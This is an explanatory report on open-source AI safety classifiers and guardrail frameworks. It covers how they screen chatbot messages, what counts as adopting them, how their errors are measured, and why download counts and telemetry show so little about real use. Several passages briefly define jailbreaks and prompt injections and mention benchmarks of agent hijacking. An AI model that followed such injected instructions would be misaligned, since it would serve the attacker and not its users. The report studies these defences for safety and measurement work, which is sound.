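# Open-source AI guardrails in use: what is known about their adoption and field performance

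## What are open-source guardrails, and what would it mean to measure their use?

A guardrail is software, separate from an AI system's main model, that inspects the model's inputs or outputs and may flag, block or alter them. Most guardrails are built around a safety classifier, a second and usually smaller model that labels text or images as safe or unsafe, often by category. Guardrails are typically used with chat assistants. The large language model behind an assistant has normally had its own safety training, and the guardrail is there for cases where that training fails or where a company wants rules that the model's maker did not build in.

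AI companies have been giving such classifiers away since 2023. Meta publishes Llama Guard and Prompt Guard, Google publishes ShieldGemma, and OpenAI publishes gpt-oss-safeguard. Developers can download these tools and put them into products. Much less is known about which products use them and how often they are right about the messages that real users send. Measuring either requires more exact definitions of "use" and "right" than the everyday ones.

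### The path of one message

Suppose a deployer (the organisation that runs the guardrail in its product) adds a classifier to a chat assistant. The classifier checks a user's question before it reaches the main model. If the question passes, the main model writes a reply, and the classifier checks that too before the user sees it. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced Meta's classifier, illustrates the need for both checks with a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and an assistant that suggests stealing one from the zoo. Only the answer is harmful. The moderation services available at the time, built for posts on websites, did not separate the task of checking users' questions from that of checking the model's replies.

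At each check, the software wraps the message in a longer prompt that contains a list of forbidden categories, the conversation so far, and an instruction to judge either the user's part or the assistant's. Llama Guard is a language model, so it answers in text. It writes "safe", or "unsafe" followed by a code for the category, which for the tiger reply is criminal planning. A language model assigns a probability to every candidate for the next token (a word or piece of a word), so the probability that the first token is "unsafe" can serve as a score between 0 and 1. The deployer can choose a threshold above which a message counts as unsafe. Some installations do not expose this score. The documentation page *Llama Guard*, from the software company Mozilla.ai, describes a wrapper that returns only the verdict and the categories.

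The label has no effect on the message until the deployer's own code acts on it. NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard Integration*, a guide to using the classifier in the company's own toolkit, has the assistant refuse to respond and stop. Guardrails AI's *Validator OnFail Actions* lists more options: the software can ask the main model to try again, repair the text, drop the offending field, return nothing, raise an error for the rest of the program to handle, or log the failure and let the text through. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) leaves developers to decide how, "if at all", to use the model's conclusions. Two companies can therefore run the same classifier and give their users quite different protection.

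### Four kinds of tool

Llama Guard is the standard example of a fixed-category classifier. The third version, which Meta released in 2024, covers fourteen categories, from violent crimes and child sexual exploitation to defamation, false information about elections and the abuse of code-running tools. Its model card (a developer's public description of a model), *Llama Guard 3 8B*, lists eight supported languages. The categories are only partly fixed. Inan and colleagues trained the first version with categories randomly removed from the list, so that it would judge a message only by the categories it was given, and they reported some success with entirely new policies. *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025) argues that classifiers of this type are still limited by the static categories they were trained on.

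Prompt-attack detectors look for attempts to make the main model misbehave. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2* looks for jailbreaks, which are instructions designed to override a model's safety features, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in outside material, such as a web page that the assistant has to summarise. It labels either kind of attack "malicious" and everything else "benign". A detector of this kind may well let through a plainly worded request for bomb-making instructions, because the request doesn't try to trick the model. Classifiers like Llama Guard are meant to catch such requests. Prompt Guard 2 has either 86 million or 22 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), compared with Llama Guard 3's 8 billion. It can process only 512 tokens at a time, so Meta advises developers to split longer prompts into segments and scan them in parallel.

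With gpt-oss-safeguard, the deployer writes the policy. The model receives this policy together with the content and works through the rules before it answers. OpenAI gives the example of a gaming forum that wants to find posts about cheating, a category that general-purpose classifiers are unlikely to have. According to OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the answer can be a bare 0 or 1, a category, or a verdict with a short rationale and a stated level of confidence. The deployer can change the rules without retraining the model. However, the model is slower than a small classifier, and OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate. For its own internal version, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select which content the slower model reviews.

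Other developers have tried to get the flexibility without the delay. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* (August 2026) presents a model that takes a policy as a yes-or-no question and returns a score from a single token. Ponak, Hunsberger and Jonak (2026), in *Welcoming Musubi's PolicyLM, and a Guide to Choosing Open Safety Models*, describe a model that scores several of a deployer's own categories in one pass, fast enough for live chat. Speed has come with drawbacks in some designs. *LPG* (2026) reports that the accuracy of DynaGuard, a fast policy-based model, changed by up to 7.4 points when only the order of the rules changed. All policy-based models make use harder to measure because the model's name no longer identifies what it screens for, so two deployers of gpt-oss-safeguard may in effect be running different guardrails.

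Frameworks are the plumbing. NeMo Guardrails, from the chip company NVIDIA, and Guardrails AI connect checks to a product and carry out whatever should follow from a verdict. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration* names five kinds of check, which NVIDIA calls rails:

- input rails, on the user's message
- retrieval rails, on passages fetched from a knowledge base
- dialog rails, on the course of the conversation
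- execution rails, on calls to outside tools
- output rails, on the reply

A check in NeMo Guardrails can call Llama Guard, mask email addresses, or have a general-purpose language model judge the text. A company that reports using the framework may therefore have no open safety classifier. Installing the framework also doesn't ensure that the checks work well. In *NeMo Guardrails*, Rebedea and colleagues (2023) tell developers to test their rails thoroughly before putting them into production.

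### Open weights and hosted services

Much of this software is not open source in the strict sense. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition, requires that a licence not discriminate against persons, groups or fields of endeavour, and in *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source* it finds that the Llama 3 licences fail this test. The licence for Llama Guard 3 forbids certain uses and requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, and users must give their contact details before downloading the model. Gpt-oss-safeguard is released under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that lets people use, modify and deploy it freely. Meta nonetheless calls Prompt Guard 2 "open-source", and many people use the term this loosely, for any tool whose code or weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) can be downloaded and run. The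 looser sense is more useful for studying adoption, because a copy running on a company's own servers is equally hard to observe under either kind of licence.

The more important contrast is with a hosted closed service, such as OpenAI's Moderation API, where the deployer sends each message to the provider, which runs the classifier and returns the result. The provider receives every request, so it could count them. A deployer with open weights can keep everything on its own machines and fine-tune the model on its own data, without the developer ever learning that the copy is in use.

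Some arrangements fall in between. Microsoft lists Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B* in its Azure catalogue, and UC San Diego offers gpt-oss-safeguard to developers through a university server, so in such cases a host may see traffic that the model's maker does not. A free tool need not be open, either. OpenAI's classifier for images of child sexual abuse, released in November 2026, costs nothing, but ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that organisations must apply and win approval first. (ROOST is a non-profit that supports open safety tools.)

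### Four stages of adoption

"The company uses Llama Guard" can mean at least four things. The company may have obtained the guardrail, integrated it into a product, switched it on, or set it to block messages based on its verdicts. Each of these needs separate evidence.

Suppose a company sells homework help to schools. In January, one of its engineers downloads Llama Guard 3 and tries it on her own computer. The company has now obtained the model, but its product has not changed. In March, she adds the model to the configuration file that NeMo Guardrails reads, which counts as integration. However, the toolkit runs only the checks listed in another part of that file, and she leaves that part empty until the exams are over. Someone inspecting the company's code in April would find Llama Guard there, even though it has not checked any pupils' messages.

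In June she lists the checks, and every message gets a verdict. Teachers had complained during a pilot that the assistant refused questions about massacres in history lessons, so the team rewrites the standard flow to record the verdict and let the message continue. The guardrail is on and produces logs every day, but it doesn't stop any messages.

By default, Guardrails AI logs a failed check without acting on it. Its *Use on_fail actions* shows a sentence with a name and an email address failing a privacy check and being returned unchanged. Deployers can have good reasons for this setting, such as seeing what a new check would have blocked before letting it block anything. A single product can also be at several stages at once. For example, it might enforce checks on user messages but only log the results for replies, or block sexual content but only record suspected defamation.

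### Counting right and wrong decisions

Suppose next that 1,000 messages pass through a guardrail, and that careful reviewers would call 100 of them unsafe.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Truly unsafe | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Truly safe | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of unsafe items that the guardrail flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of safe items that it wrongly flags, here 45 out of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are actually unsafe, here 80 out of 125, or 64%. Prevalence is the share of all traffic that is unsafe, here 10%. Lowering the threshold generally raises both recall and the false positive rate, so a deployer has to decide how many wrongly refused history questions to accept for each additional threat caught. Precision depends on the traffic as well as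 the classifier, and it falls as unsafe messages become rarer.

Developers publish such figures from their own tests. For assistant replies in English, Meta reports that Llama Guard 3 has a recall of 93.1%, a false positive rate of 4.0% and a precision of 94.7%. For replies that involve search or code tools, the false positive rate is 17.6% and precision drops to 77.4%. The figures for English replies imply that about 43% of the test items were unsafe, which is surely far more than an ordinary product sees. The false positive rate also depends on which safe items are tested. Mozilla.ai measured Llama Guard 3 on XSTest and OR-Bench, two collections designed to provoke wrongful refusals, and got false positive rates of 2.8% and 12.6%. The homework company can't use either rate to predict how often the guardrail would wrongly flag its pupils' messages.

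Whether content is "truly" unsafe depends on who sets the policy, and reasonable people draw the line in different places. Under the guidelines that Inan and colleagues wrote, a reply to a person who expresses an intent to self-harm is a violation unless it links to suitable health resources, even if it is supportive. A counselling charity might judge some supportive replies without such links to be safe, which would change the classifier's measured recall and precision even though its outputs stayed the same. An error rate is therefore nearly meaningless unless it is reported with the policy used to decide what counts as unsafe.

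### Why adoption and field performance are separate questions

Field performance means how often a guardrail is right and wrong on the real traffic of a deployed product, and what follows from its decisions. Adoption figures do not measure this. A classifier may spread because it is free and easy to install, yet miss most of what matters in the languages or slang of a particular user base. Excellent performance in one product also does not show how many others have the tool switched on. With the homework company's logging setup, engineers could measure recall and precision quite well by having people review a sample of messages, even though the guardrail protected nobody. Estimating the harm that guardrails prevent would require data on both adoption and field performance, for the same products over the same period.

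The demand for performance figures is clearest in child safety. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, argue that such figures help deployers set thresholds and decide when to bring in human reviewers, show developers what to improve, and point researchers and funders to the gaps. Their main example is OpenAI's image classifier, a controlled-access tool, but the same reasoning applies to open ones. In OpenAI's test, the classifier's main signal caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other reported racial groups. A deployer who saw only the overall recall would miss this gap. In the same month, ROOST announced an independent project to map the accuracy of child-safety detection tools.

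Regulators would find both kinds of answer useful, especially the stages of adoption. If a rule only required companies to "use" a guardrail, the homework company could truthfully say in June that it complied.

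## What do download counts show about adoption?

Download counts are the easiest adoption figures to find. Many open-source guardrails are available on the Hub, Hugging Face's website for sharing AI models, where model pages show a figure labelled "Downloads last month". In September 2026, that figure was 4,494,080 for Meta's first Prompt Guard, the small prompt-attack detector from 2024. One computer can produce thousands of downloads, so the count can be far higher than the number of new users.

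### What Hugging Face counts

A model on the Hugging Face Hub is stored in a folder called a repository, which holds the weights, sometimes in several pieces or formats, and small files that help software load them. If Hugging Face counted requests for every file, one person fetching one model could be counted as many downloads. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* explains that the company counts only requests for certain "query files", which it chooses for each type of model. The default query file is a settings file called config.json.

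Hugging Face counts both GET requests, which fetch the file, and HEAD requests, which ask only for information about it, such as its size or whether it has changed. The count can therefore go up without anybody fetching the weights. On a literal reading of the rule, a program that checks the settings file and then fetches it adds two downloads. For models in the GGUF format, which packs a whole model into a single file, Hugging Face instead counts every GGUF file, so a person who copies a repository containing eight versions of a model adds eight downloads.

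The displayed figure covers the last 30 days, which confused a researcher who was collecting daily data in 2025 and saw some models' totals shrink overnight. In the forum thread *Model download statistics*, another user pointed out that the all-time total is a separate field. However, in *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026), a developer reported that the all-time count for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese language model, had fallen by 693,748 (10.4%) in five days. A true running total cannot fall, so at least one of the readings must have been wrong. Hugging Face's staff replied that they knew of the issue and were working on it. A participant in the same thread had collected earlier cases, including models whose counts stayed at zero because of how the counting rules treated their files, so very low figures can also be misleading.

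Hugging Face also counts repeat requests for models. For datasets, it counts everything that one internet address downloads within five minutes as a single download, according to its *Datasets Download Stats*, but it has no such rule for models. Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics* warns publishers that their download figures are not deduplicated by user.

### Why one company can look like thousands, or like none

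Suppose the homework company from the previous section runs Prompt Guard on its own servers, and each server loads the model from the Hub when it starts. The company starts extra servers every afternoon, when pupils are busy, and shuts them down at night. Its engineers also run automated tests after every code change, on temporary machines that start with empty disks. The company alone could easily make hundreds of requests a day. Saving a local copy (a cache) may not prevent these requests, because the loading software can still send a HEAD request to check that the copy is current.

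Now suppose an engineer downloads the model once, in January, and saves it to the company's internal storage, where all its servers can load it. The company adds one or two downloads in January and none afterwards, even if it goes on to check millions of messages. No fixed correction can therefore convert downloads into users, because the ratio between them depends on each company's engineering practices.

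Copies of a model split its download count further. Developers often publish quantised versions, which store the weights with less precision so that the model needs less memory. Gravitee's *Llama-Prompt-Guard-2-86M-onnx*, for example, is a converted and quantised copy of Meta's newer detector in a separate repository, so requests for it do not add to the count on Meta's page. Some copies barely affect the total, such as scikit-plots' re-upload of OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*, which had 15 downloads in a month. Other distributors keep their own counts. LM Studio's listing of *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*, for people who run models on their own computers, showed 8,200 downloads in August 2026 but did not state the period, so adding that figure to a 30-day count from the Hub would make little sense.

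Hosted services leave much more use uncounted. The computing company Groq runs the newer Prompt Guard on its own machines, and Groq's *Prompt Guard 2 86M* lists a price of four cents per million tokens. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, also hosts Meta's Llama Guard 3. Customers of either company can use these models without contacting the Hub, and the host might need to download a model only once to serve all of them.

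### Counts for the main classifiers

The figures below come mostly from stored copies of model pages on the Hub, including Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* and the pages for Qwen3Guard, a family of safety classifiers from Alibaba's Qwen team. Protect AI's *Model Card for deberta-v3-base-prompt-injection-v2* describes the prompt-injection detector in the table. Two figures come from less direct sources. The one for Llama Guard 3 is from a user's saved list of models, 5OUNDWAVE5's *llama*, and the one for OpenAI's smaller model is from an unofficial mirror of OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*.

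| Classifier | Downloads in the previous 30 days | Date of the copy |
|---|---:|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B | 1,334,225 | June 2026 |
| Protect AI's injection detector | 228,378 | May 2025 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | about 114,000 | January 2025 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 76,428 | May 2026 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 59,013 | June 2026 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B | 11,613 | March 2026 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 5,595 | August 2026 |

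These download counts don't reliably rank the models by adoption, partly because their dates span nineteen months. Qwen presents the two Qwen3Guard models with the same description and the same list of harm categories, but the smaller one had about 115 times as many downloads. It may have many more users because it is cheaper to run. A small model is also convenient for automated tests and for systems that start and stop often, and both inflate the count. Some of the gap could also be growth, since the two figures are three months apart.

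The most downloaded detectors are not necessarily the most accurate. In spring 2025 Protect AI's detector had nearly eight times as many monthly downloads as Meta's first Prompt Guard. Meta compared the two on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which attackers try to hijack an AI agent. With each detector allowed to reduce the agent's usefulness by 3%, Protect AI's model prevented 22.2% of attacks and Prompt Guard prevented 67.6%. Meta was testing its own product against a competitor's, which is a reason to doubt the size of the gap. Still, the downloads may have had little to do with accuracy. Protect AI's model card points developers to LLM Guard, a toolkit that can use the detector, and people who install a toolkit do not necessarily compare the models inside it.

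### The case of the two Prompt Guards

Meta replaced the first Prompt Guard in 2025 and writes in its documentation that developers "should migrate" to Prompt Guard 2, which it calls a drop-in replacement for all use cases. Yet the old model's download count has risen sharply. The early figures come from 5OUNDWAVE5's list and Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M*. The first figure for the new model comes from the page where developers accept Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) before downloading it, and the figure for a smaller, faster version comes from Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 22M*.

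| Date of the copy | Model | Downloads in the previous 30 days |
|---|---|---:|
| January 2025 | Prompt Guard (old) | about 9,030 |
| April 2025 | Prompt Guard (old) | 29,428 |
| 14 April 2026 | Prompt Guard 2 86M | 18,649 |
| 2 May 2026 | Prompt Guard 2 22M | 7,722 |
| 19 June 2026 | Prompt Guard (old) | about 1,030,000 |
| 9 September 2026 | Prompt Guard (old) | 4,494,080 |

The last figure for the old model is about 241 times the figure for Prompt Guard 2 86M. That comparison is skewed against the new model because the two snapshots are five months apart and the old model's count was changing fast. Using the June figure from Hugging Face, taken only two months after the new model's, lowers the ratio to about 55, or about 39 if both sizes of the new model are counted. None of these ratios compares counts from the same month, and the new model's count may also have risen over the summer.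 But it would have had to grow many times over to close the gap.

The old model is also worse on Meta's own test. Meta set each detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless prompts, then measured the share of attacks it caught. The old model caught 21.2% and Prompt Guard 2 86M caught 97.5%. If a product received 10,000 prompts, 100 of them attacks, and these rates held, either detector would wrongly flag 99 harmless prompts, but the old one would catch about 21 attacks and the new one 97 or 98. The old model is no faster, since both take 92.4 milliseconds to check a maximum-length prompt on the same hardware.

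The 21.2% depends on the strict threshold. Meta reported that in its 2024 tests the old model caught 97.5% of jailbreaks from a dataset not used in its training, with a false positive rate of 3.9%. The two tests used different prompts, so their results are not directly comparable. Still, a deployer willing to refuse more harmless prompts might find the old model adequate and never notice how poorly it performs at stricter thresholds.

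#### Developers who never switched

Inertia probably explains some of the gap, since code that loads the old model by name will keep loading it until someone edits that line. The edit is also harder than Meta's phrase "drop-in replacement" suggests. The old model sorts text into three classes, "benign", "injection" and "jailbreak", and the new one has only two. Meta's sample code for the old model reads the third score, which the new model does not produce, so a developer who changed only the name would get an error. A product that blocks whatever the detector labels "jailbreak" could fare worse, because the new model never gives that label and the product would block nothing.

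Other developers may want the old design. Its "injection" label was meant for any instruction that looks out of place, even a sentence telling an assistant to recommend one product over all others. Meta dropped the label because it found the objective too broad to be useful, but a deployer that screens web pages might still find it useful.

The count grew 35-fold between April 2025 and June 2026, then more than fourfold again by September. This growth must have come from new installations or from existing ones making more requests, because inertia alone would only keep the count from falling.

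New installations of Meta's 2024 model are plausible because some third-party instructions and catalogues still include it. Orchestra Research's *Prompt Guard*, a set of instructions that AI coding agents can install, still loads the model by name and lists its recall as above 99% and its false positive rate as below 1%. Those figures resemble Meta's results on test data drawn from the same datasets as the training data. An agent that follows the instructions will put the old model into a new product, and the user may never learn that a newer version exists. Microsoft's Azure catalogue also still listed the old model in June 2026. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Prompt Guard*, however, lists only the two new models as supported.

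#### A few very busy machines

The surge could also come from a small number of systems. The September figure averages about 1.7 requests per second. A program that checks the settings file once a minute makes 43,200 requests in 30 days, so 104 such programs would produce the whole count, and one large company could run that many by accident.

A hosting service may also account for some of the old model's downloads. In September, Hugging Face listed the old model's inference status as "warm", meaning at least one hosting provider connected to the Hub had it ready to run. In April, no such provider offered Prompt Guard 2 86M. If a host often reloads or re-checks the old model, its requests could add to the count, and Hugging Face doesn't mention excluding such requests when it describes its counting method. Customers who use the new model through Groq don't add to its download count.

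Public traces of use weakly support this kind of explanation. Hugging Face lists the Spaces (small hosted web applications) that use each model. The old Prompt Guard had 21 in April 2025 and 31 in September 2026, while its monthly downloads grew about 150-fold. Several of the 31 have names that suggest coursework or trials, such as "CAI_assignment2". Llama Guard 4 had 100 Spaces in May 2026, with less than a fiftieth of the old Prompt Guard's downloads. The old Prompt Guard's "likes" from users rose from 204 in January 2025 to 399 in September 2026, so interest grew, but far more slowly than downloads. Commercial products mostly leave no such traces, because companies can install the model privately without creating a Space.

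The most likely explanation for the 4.5 million downloads seems to be that a modest number of automated systems make most of them, and that inertia and outdated instructions keep the old model in use. The evidence is too thin for much confidence in this explanation, and it does not support the claim that the old model has 241 times as many users as the new one.

### Records that could settle it

Hugging Face has data that could distinguish between these explanations. Publishers on its most expensive plan can pay extra for a log that lists each request's time, type, and country, the name sent by the requesting software, and a scrambled identifier for the account or internet address. The identifier hides who the downloader is, but requests from the same account or address share the same identifier. Meta could buy this log for Prompt Guard, but outsiders cannot.

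If a few systems caused the surge, a few identifiers would account for most of the requests, probably with many HEAD requests at regular intervals. If adoption were broad, the log would contain thousands of identifiers across many countries, each with a modest total. The log could also show whether the old model's downloaders were already fetching it before Prompt Guard 2 came out. If most of them started later, developers or their coding agents are still choosing the old model, and Meta has a problem with its documentation as well as with its existing users.

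An easier check, which anyone could start today, is to record the public counts for both models every day. This would allow true same-day comparisons and help show whether downloads come from a few sources or many, because thousands of unconnected companies rarely start or stop on the same day. A sudden fall of three million would suggest that somebody had fixed a script, although after the errors of June 2026 an observer would first have to rule out a correction by Hugging Face. The public figures don't include past counts, so outsiders need to save each day's count at the time.

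Even the full log would not show the later stages of adoption, because the Hub does not record whether users switch the detector on or let it block messages. Regular requests from one account suggest that the model is part of a working system, but that system might be a product or a nightly test.

### Larger studies, and the frameworks

Researchers who study open models as a whole also rely on downloads. *Economies of Open Intelligence* covers 851,000 models from June 2020 to August 2025. *The ATOM Report* follows about 1,500 models and also measures the number of derivative models people build from each one and the share of inference, meaning the running of models. At that scale, some of the noise may average out, and a trend over several years can remain visible despite considerable miscounting. Hugging Face advises researchers that download counts are "useful but imperfect" and less reliable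 for fine-grained rankings or absolute comparisons. That caution applies to comparing one guardrail with another.

The Hub's task labels are little help in identifying guardrails in such data. Prompt Guard is labeled "text classification", like tools that sort film reviews into good and bad, while Llama Guard 3 has the "text generation" label used for ordinary chat models. A breakdown by task would therefore mix guardrails with models unrelated to safety, so a researcher would have to compile the list of guardrails by hand.

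The extra measures in *The ATOM Report* would be useful for such a list. Inference figures are a much more direct measure of use than downloads, but those from hosting companies leave out models that deployers run privately, as many do with guardrails. Derivatives are harder to interpret. In March 2026, Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B had 11 quantised versions, one fine-tuned version and fewer than 12,000 monthly downloads. The quantised versions show that people wanted to run the model on smaller machines. A fine-tuned version is perhaps a better sign of serious interest, since somebody trained the classifier further, but companies that fine-tune a guardrail on their own users' messages have good reason not to publish the result.

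Frameworks such as NeMo Guardrails and Guardrails AI need separate figures because developers install them as software packages from other sites. Package counts are inflated in the same way, since automated tests often reinstall every package from scratch. Public code that lists a framework among its requirements is somewhat better evidence, because a person or an agent at least decided to include it. That would establish integration, the second stage of adoption, for projects whose code is open. It would leave out most commercial products and would not show which checks the developers had chosen.

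## Why is guardrail use so hard to see from outside?

Several parties each hold different information about a guardrail in use. When the homework company runs Llama Guard 3, Hugging Face has a record of the download, the company has the verdicts and the teachers' complaints, and a pupil sees at most a refusal. The table shows what each kind of party normally has. A gateway is a service that passes messages between a product and the models it uses.

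| Party | What it can see | What it normally cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Distributor, such as Hugging Face or Meta | Downloads, and answers to any access form | Whether the guardrail is in a product, and what it flags |
| Maker of the surrounding software, such as NVIDIA | Settings, from installations that send usage data | Messages, verdicts and the deployer's name |
| Hosting service or gateway | Calls, the customer's account, and verdicts as they pass through | What the product does with a verdict, and whether the verdict was right |
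| Deployer | Messages, verdicts, blocked requests and complaints | Misses that nobody reports, and other companies' results |
| User | Their own message, and the reply or refusal | Which part of the system refused, and why |

The deployer comes closest to seeing the whole chain, but it won't know which harmful messages got through unless somebody reads a sample of the messages the guardrail passed. It also can't easily tell whether its error rate is normal, because other companies rarely publish theirs.

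A host may choose to keep less data than it could. Cloudflare charges by the token for Meta's Llama Guard 3, so it has to measure how much text each customer sends, but it also promises "zero data retention" for the model. If that promise covers verdicts as well as messages, Cloudflare could report how much text the model processes but not how often it flags content.

Users often can't tell whether a guardrail is in use, because a refusal from the main model can look the same as one from a guardrail, and a guardrail that only logs its verdicts leaves no visible sign. Some products do give users a sign. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), ChatGPT will interrupt attempts to find child sexual abuse material (CSAM) with a warning, remove the conversation and pause the user's access for 24 hours. A user who gets this warning knows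 that the conversation was flagged, but not necessarily by which classifier.

### Why downloaded weights report nothing back

Hugging Face lists eleven files in the repository for Meta's first Prompt Guard: the weights, settings, files for splitting text into tokens, documentation, the licence, a picture and a few housekeeping files. None is a program that could open a network connection or count the messages the model classifies.

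Any report therefore has to come from the software that loads the weights. The deployer chooses that software and can usually change its settings.

### What the surrounding software sends

NeMo Guardrails sends usage data to its maker by default. NVIDIA's *Telemetry* says that each running copy sends one report when it starts and another every ten minutes. A report includes the software version, the operating system, the type of service that runs the main model, the number of checks, and whether they apply to inputs, outputs or other stages. It also lists which of NeMo's built-in features are active, using 24 possible values that include "llama_guard".

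These reports are considerably better evidence than a download. Before the exams, the homework company had put Llama Guard in its configuration file but left the list of checks empty, so NVIDIA would have received a report of zero configured checks. The count would have risen in June. Among companies that send reports, NVIDIA could therefore distinguish those that had only integrated a guardrail from those that had switched it on. NVIDIA could not tell that the homework company lets every flagged message continue. The reports include the number of rules a deployer has written, but not their names or contents, and they contain no figures on individual requests.

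The reports also leave out model names. If a company connects gpt-oss-safeguard through its own rules, those rules are included in the count of custom rules, but NVIDIA doesn't learn which classifier the company chose. This omission is a design decision, since NVIDIA's *Telemetry and Privacy* states that Data Designer, another NVIDIA tool, reports the names of the models it uses and the number of tokens.

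Counting companies is harder still. NeMo generates a new random identifier each time a process (one running copy of a program) starts, so two runs by the same user get unrelated identifiers. If the homework company kept four processes running all month and started twenty more every afternoon, it would produce 604 identifiers in 30 days. The ten-minute reports let NVIDIA count how many processes are running at once, which in this case is never more than 24, but they don't show whether those processes belong to one company or several. NVIDIA's broader NeMo Platform keeps its identifier for 30 days, which would make it easier to recognise repeat use within a month.

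NVIDIA avoids one problem with download counts by having NeMo send no data when it detects that it is running in an automated test, so that the figures reflect real deployments. NVIDIA also writes that it might publish charts showing which safety features people use most. Such a chart would be useful evidence about Llama Guard's use, but only among NeMo users who leave the reporting on.

vLLM, a popular program for running language models on servers, also reports by default. According to vLLM's *Usage Stats Collection*, the purpose is to learn which hardware and model configurations are common. The program sends the cloud provider, the type and number of processors, the memory, the software version and the model's architecture, meaning its general design. As the source code of vLLM shows, it then sends a short signal every ten minutes for as long as it runs.

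A model's architecture is not enough to identify it as a guardrail. Meta made Llama Guard 3 by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose language model. Fine-tuning changes the numbers in a model but usually not its architecture, so a server running Llama Guard 3 would probably look the same in vLLM's data as one running an ordinary Llama chatbot. vLLM's developers publish part of their data in aggregated form, but publishing it more often would not help identify guardrails, because the reports don't include the model's name.

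Deployers can turn off either program's reports with a setting or by creating a small file, though with NeMo they have to do this before the program starts. A general setting called DO_NOT_TRACK also turns off both programs' reports. A company that applies it to all its servers will be missing from both NVIDIA's and vLLM's data, so comparing the two would not reveal its absence. Banks and hospitals may be especially likely to do this, and their guardrails are among those that outsiders would most like to know about.

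Hugging Face's *Collection of Usage Statistics* describes a program for serving language models that reports usage only when it runs inside Docker, a common way of packaging software. The program reports when it starts, every 15 minutes while it runs, and when it stops. It is unclear whether any usage data reaches the makers of Guardrails AI or of LLM Guard, the toolkit that Protect AI recommends for its injection detector.

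### Records that stay with the deployer

Guardrail software can produce much more detailed records for the company that runs it. Guardrails AI supports OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what a program does and how long each step takes. A deployer can use it to see how much delay each check adds and how often messages pass or fail. It can send these records to a Guardrails AI dashboard template or to a collector on its own private network. "Telemetry" can therefore mean data that goes to the software's maker, as in NVIDIA's usage reports, or data that the deployer sends where it chooses, as with OpenTelemetry.

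Even deployers may lack simple totals of traffic, errors and blocked requests. NVIDIA's *Metrics for Guardrails* describes counters for these, but they are available only in preview, in a newer NeMo engine that developers have to select. Users of the other engine have to work out the totals from detailed traces of individual requests.

A shared format would make it easier to compare records from different companies. OpenTelemetry has conventions for generative AI, which are agreed names for items such as the model's provider or the user's input. Greptime (2026), a database company, traces how these conventions grew to cover chat histories, evaluation results, tool calls and document retrieval. Formats for recording guardrail decisions have developed less consistently. NVIDIA marks NeMo's names for guardrail events as separate from the OpenTelemetry conventions. Microsoft has its own format,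 which records each guardrail check as a step under the model or tool call it protects and allows several checks per call. The OpenTelemetry conventions are still changing, and *Moved* directs developers to a new repository for them, so a common format for guardrail decisions may yet emerge or may already be in draft.

Standard names would make it easier for a hundred companies to answer if somebody asked how many messages their guardrails had blocked last month. At present, one company might count every failed check and another every refused message, and a single message can fail several checks. Even with standard names, researchers and regulators would not receive these counts automatically.

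### What distributors learn from forms and approvals

When a model's weights are fully open, as with gpt-oss-safeguard, the distributor learns little about users beyond the fact that they downloaded it, and nothing about people who get a copy elsewhere.

Meta requires anyone who wants the Prompt Guard weights to fill in a form with their name, date of birth, country, affiliation and job title (student, research graduate, AI researcher, AI developer or engineer, reporter, or other). The form also records a location based on their IP address. Meta could use the answers to count the organisations whose staff have obtained the model, which would measure adoption much better than counting requests from servers.

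But Meta doesn't ask what the person plans to build. The homework company's engineer would give the same answers for an afternoon's experiment as for a product used by a million pupils, and she doesn't have to update them when the product launches. Her colleagues can use the copy she saved, so even a large deployment may appear in Meta's records only as one engineer's form from January.

Researchers could also look for traces of guardrail use through Meta's licence, which requires companies that offer a product or service containing the model to display "Built with Llama" on a website, in the product or in its documentation. They would have trouble picking out guardrails by searching for the phrase, because the same rule covers products that use Llama as their main model. The licence does not require deployers to report how they use the guardrail or how well it works.

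OpenAI gets far more information about the use of its image classifier for CSAM. ROOST writes that organisations seeking approval must have a way to review flagged images and report them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such reports. OpenAI therefore knows which organisations have access and has some assurance that a person can act on the results. Early partners also reported their test results. According to Newsroom America, for example, the company fal told OpenAI what share of the high-confidence flags its reviewers had confirmed. A distributor can't get that figure from download counts or a form filled in beforehand.

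OpenAI's approval process explains only part of this. The classifier is also a hosted service, so approved organisations send their images to OpenAI. If OpenAI had given them the weights instead, it would know who had the classifier but might not know how much they used it. The provider of a hosted service without an approval process would see the traffic but might know little about the customer's product or its reviewers.

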